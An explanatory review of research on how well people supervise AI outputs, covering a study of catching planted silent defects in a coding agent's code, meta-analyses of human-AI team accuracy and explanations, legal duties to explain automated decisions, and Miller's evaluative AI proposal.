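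Thirty-six people who knew some Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. They could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible failure, which made an automatic test fail and came with a comment about the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the test did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions.

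People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. They could hardly miss visible failures, because they could not move on until the automatic test passed. The study's design therefore accounts for part of the contrast between visible failures and silent defects. A failed test alerts people to a problem, as the blue section did in the maze experiments, but nothing alerts them to a silent defect.

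The researchers traced how far people got with each silent defect:

| Stage | Number of cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects in less targeted ways. The most common failure was checking something irrelevant to the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In another five cases, participants produced evidence that revealed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

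Confidence was again a poor guide to whether the code was correct. In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on these tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference cannot all be attributed to more careful checking.

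Participants also wore glasses that tracked their gaze. Across all the silent defects, people's eyes settled on an average of 147 points per minute when they fixed the defect and 167 when they missed it. But the pattern reversed among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, so gaze could not reliably show who was checking effectively. Time without typing was more informative. It made up 62% of the task when people fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

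A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between (p = 0.046). Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the defects varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty, but they treat it as suggestive. If it is right, a single success may be enough for a supervisor to stop looking closely, however much of the record is on the screen.

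## Pooled results and the aims of explainable AI

Many of the experiments on agents had between 12 and 36 participants, too few to determine whether showing more of the record helps. A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. The analyst converts each result to a common unit, such as Hedges' *g*, then averages them, giving more weight to more precise results.

Suppose one experiment estimates the effect of an explanation at 0.40 with a standard error of 0.20, and a larger one estimates it at 0.10 with a standard error of 0.10. To pool them, each estimate is usually weighted by one divided by its squared standard error, which gives 25 for the first and 100 for the second. The pooled estimate is (25 × 0.40 + 100 × 0.10) / 125 = 0.16.

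This calculation assumes both experiments measured the same true effect. Highlights in a beer review and a paragraph about physics probably don't have the same effect, so analysts in this field use a *random-effects model*, which allows the true effect to differ between experiments. The model adds the variance of the true effects to each squared standard error. If that variance is 0.04, the weights become 12.5 and 20, and the pooled estimate rises to 0.22. This estimate is an average over different situations, so it may be a poor prediction for any one of them.

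A *moderator* is a feature of experiments that is associated with larger or smaller effects, such as the kind of task or the presence of an explanation. Analysts test a moderator by grouping the results by that feature and comparing the groups' pooled estimates. Because nobody randomly assigns explanations to experiments, a moderator analysis shows a correlation between studies, even if every study randomly assigned its participants.

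### What the pooled experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the results. The agents had included 420 papers by October 2026. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered only 33 studies, but compared people who saw an AI's answer and an explanation with people who saw the answer without one.

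| Analysis | Comparison | Effect sizes | *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI vs person alone | 370 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| | Person with AI vs the better of the two alone | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| *AutoAnalysis*, 2026 | Person with AI vs person alone | 1,955 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| | Person with AI vs the better of the two alone | 171 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
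| Haag, 2026 | AI and explanation vs person alone | 38 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| | AI and explanation vs AI without explanation | 68 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but not as well as the better of the person or the AI working alone. The house-price experiments showed the same pattern of augmentation without complementary performance, and it still holds with generative AI.

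Only 54 of the 451 experiments in *AutoAnalysis* also measured the AI alone, and these may not be typical. Leaving out eight unusual ones reduces the shortfall relative to the AI alone from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still significant. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people working alone, so the estimated gain of 0.53 may be too high. The agents could also have misread papers, although a model from another company checked the figures taken from 30 papers and found no errors.

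In the 2024 analysis, the combination of person and AI beat both by 0.46 when people were better at the task than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

By contrast, neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly moderated either outcome. The researchers suggested that the field might put less emphasis on both, but that advice goes further than the result supports. The experiments differed so much in other ways that a modest effect of explanations could easily have gone undetected. The researchers also suspected that the effect might depend on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check.

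### Why the link with explanations may not be causal

In *AutoAnalysis*, the gain over people working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). *AutoAnalysis* tested many moderators without correcting for the number of tests, but this result would survive the strictest common correction for up to about 25 tests. Other differences between the experiments are therefore a bigger concern than chance.

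The gain was also larger when the AI was better than people at the task, people and the AI divided the work, or the participants were not crowdworkers. Suppose explanations have no effect, but experiments with a strong AI show a gain of 0.7 and those with a weak AI a gain of 0.1. If 80% of the experiments with explanations used a strong AI, their average gain would be 0.58. If only 40% of those without explanations did, their average would be 0.34. Explanations would then appear to add 0.24 despite having no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each moderator separately, so their method can't rule this out. They call the comparisons exploratory and ask for controlled experiments.

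Even if explanations did cause the larger gain, they may have done so only by persuading people to accept more answers from an AI that was better at the task than they were. Persuasion alone could produce the pattern the researchers report, in which explanations were significantly linked to doing better than a person alone but not to outperforming the better of the two partners.

Both analyses recorded whether the AI gave an explanation but not how much it explained, so a highlighted word and a thousand-word reasoning trace count the same. Averaging over both could hide a benefit from short explanations and harm from long ones, or the reverse. Recording the number of words would help only a little, since researchers who show long explanations probably also choose harder tasks and different models. Pooling only experiments that varied length within the same task would be better, but there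 are few of these.

### The effect of adding an explanation

Haag's last comparison comes closest to isolating what an explanation adds. Across 7,706 people, the benefit was 0.09 standard deviations. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is less than one point of accuracy. An experiment would need about 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, so it is not surprising that experiments with 25 to 100 people per group have often failed to detect one.

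The true average may be even smaller. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment or excluding participants afterwards. The estimated benefit was 0.28 in high-risk studies but a non-significant 0.05 in low-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The whole interval is below 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect, so this is better evidence against a substantial average benefit than a single null result.

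Explanation type made no significant difference. The estimates were 0.11 for explanations that show how much each input mattered, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for explanations of what would have changed the answer. Haag included only tasks scored as right or wrong and only these three types, so the result doesn't cover retrieved documents or the paragraphs that chatbots write. Some of the comparison groups also saw a confidence score, which may have made the explanations look less useful than they would compared with an answer alone.

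### Explanations with feedback

People might need practice to learn which explanations to believe. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked whether participants in the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis learned the right answer after each case (*outcome feedback*). Only ten papers had any conditions with this feedback.

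People who had explanations but no feedback did worse with the AI than the better of the two did alone (*g* = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11, from 148 effect sizes). People who had both explanations and feedback seemed to do better with the AI than either did alone (*g* = 0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48, from 24 effect sizes). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

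This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero and is based on only a few papers. None of them varied feedback within an experiment, so the papers with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. In their supplement, Berger and colleagues cite the 2021 experiment on beer and book reviews, which gave participants feedback. In that experiment, evenly matched people and AI did better together than either did alone, whether or not the AI's advice came with explanations.

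The published comparison also leaves open whether explanations help people who already get feedback, which is what a designer would want to know. It shows only that, among studies with explanations, results were better in those with feedback. Answering the designer's question requires comparing feedback with and without explanations. The 2021 review tasks included that comparison and found no significant benefit from explanations. The 2026 experiment on neutral and persuasive explanations, in which people learned the right answer after every case, also found no significant benefit.

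Quick feedback is also rare in many of the jobs where explanations seem most useful. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### What explainable AI is for

Explainable AI was meant to do more than improve accuracy. In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, invited proposals for a programme called Explainable AI, intended to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA proposed to judge explanations by users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance on a task, whether they trusted the system appropriately, and whether they could find and correct its errors.

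Laws on automated decisions add two further aims, human oversight and the ability of affected people to challenge a decision. Each aim needs its own evidence:

| Aim | Evidence that an explanation serves it |
|---|---|
| Understanding | People predict the system's behaviour on new cases better, including cases where it fails |
| Warranted trust | People rely on the system more where it is accurate and less where it is not |
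| Better decisions | Joint accuracy is higher than with the AI's answer alone |
| Finding faults | Developers or auditors find more faults that researchers have planted, without many false alarms |
| Human oversight | Supervisors stop or correct more harmful outputs under a normal workload |
| Contesting a decision | People with a wrong decision find the error and get it corrected more often |

An explanation can serve one of these aims and fail another. The nutrition experiments, for example, tested whether people learned from explanations but not whether they could catch the AI's mistakes. The table omits satisfaction, one of DARPA's measures, because people have often liked explanations that did not improve their decisions.

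Finding faults in a model also requires a different kind of explanation from checking a single answer. For checking an answer, Fok and Weld ask only that the explanation let people verify it. An auditor who wants to know whether a lending model uses applicants' postcodes needs an explanation that accurately describes what the model did. The auditor also has days to study it, so a record too long for a loan officer might be the right length.

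### Legal duties to explain

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people rights over decisions that significantly affect them and are made solely by automated means. They are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and can contest the decision. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered how much information this requires in the case of an Austrian customer. A phone company had refused her a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment.

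The court ruled that the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. More detail can therefore make an explanation legally worse in this setting.

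American credit rules take a similar approach. A lender that turns down an applicant has to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Writing only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. But according to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets oversight requirements for high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. These requirements do not yet apply. When they do, the people overseeing such a system will have to be able to interpret its output, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. An explanation that makes an officer accept more wrong answers would work against this last requirement, even if the officer found it clear. The Act also provides for people affected by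 certain high-risk decisions to get an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

Experiments on joint accuracy study the loan officer, so they can't show whether explanations fulfill these duties to applicants. A suitable experiment would give applicants refusals, some based on an error such as someone else's missed payment. It would then measure whether applicants who were refused in error noticed the mistake and appealed successfully, and whether those who were refused correctly wasted time on hopeless appeals. Varying the number of reasons from one to ten would test the advice about four reasons.

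### Evidence instead of recommendations

Some researchers think explaining a recommendation is the wrong way to help people decide. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, makes this case in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* by describing two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most explainable AI resembles Bluster and encourages people to fixate on one option.

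Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, which resembles Prudence. In his example, a doctor diagnoses a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The system narrows these to three without ranking them, and the doctor chooses which to examine. For one type of cancer, the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding count in favour, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against. He bases the design on research into how experts decide, including a study in which trainee anaesthetists did best when they quickly formed a hypothesis and looked for evidence against it.

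He also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort. He therefore recommends the approach for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to consider. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, similarly warns that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

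*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The evidence showed how strongly each of six features supported or opposed a price category. A feature supports the "high" category if it is more common among high-priced houses than among the rest. If 60% of high-priced houses have a certain build quality and 20% of the others do, the ratio is 3 and the weight of evidence is its natural logarithm, about 1.1. A ratio below 1 gives a negative weight.

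One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence about it. Another saw only that evidence, and the third saw evidence about all three categories but no answer.

| | Answer and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Differed from the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

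The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true, so it penalises confident mistakes. The group with evidence on all three categories scored significantly better than either of the other groups and took no longer.

The test favoured the proposal, however, because the AI was wrong on half of the houses. Compared with the first group, people with evidence on all three categories agreed with the AI 20.6 percentage points less often when it was wrong, but also 6.6 points less often when it was right. Even if they had chosen the right category every time they avoided a wrong answer, they would have been correct more often than the first group only with an AI that was right less than about 76% of the time. They also saw three times as much evidence, so the experiment changed the amount of information as well as the approach.

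*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit. In the experiment, 375 people estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, and the AI scored 0.178.

| What people saw | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| The AI's estimate | 0.173 |
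| Evidence for and against | 0.185 |
| Nothing from the AI | 0.200 |
| The AI's estimate and the evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence for and against, behind buttons | 0.230 |

The last version had the worst average, although it is the closest to Miller's proposal because people chose what to look at. The differences between the five groups were not significant (p = 0.154). By a rough calculation, the best and worst averages are about three standard errors apart, but this is the largest gap among ten possible comparisons. Only 63% of the people with buttons opened the evidence in every round, so uptake was low, as Miller feared. They also had little chance to learn how to use the evidence, because they each saw four cases and got feedback only at the end.

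Both experiments used laypeople on short tasks, whereas Miller had in mind experts making important decisions. The experiments are therefore weak tests of his full proposal, but they give no reason to expect that withholding a recommendation will reliably improve decisions.

### Aims other than accuracy

Defenders of explanations can reply that explanations are still useful even if their effects on accuracy are disappointing. Miller himself accepts that they have other uses, such as verifying a system, meeting regulations and making scientific discoveries. He also thinks recommendations may remain the best approach when an organisation makes very large numbers of decisions. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) report inconclusive results on accuracy. They also point out that decision-making is not the only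 goal, but that explanations should at least not make decisions worse.

The argument that explanations serve aims besides accuracy is strongest for people affected by a decision. An applicant refused a loan because of someone else's debt needs to know the reason, even if it wouldn't have helped the loan officer. The argument is weaker when the aim is understanding or oversight, because its defenders still have to show that explanations help people understand more or catch more harmful outputs. Experiments may show that they don't, just as they may show no gain in accuracy.

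The aims also do not all require showing the same information to the same people. A lender could send an applicant three reasons for a refusal without showing those reasons to the loan officer before the decision. If the applicant appealed, the officer reviewing the case would need the reasons and the records behind them to check whether the reasons were true.
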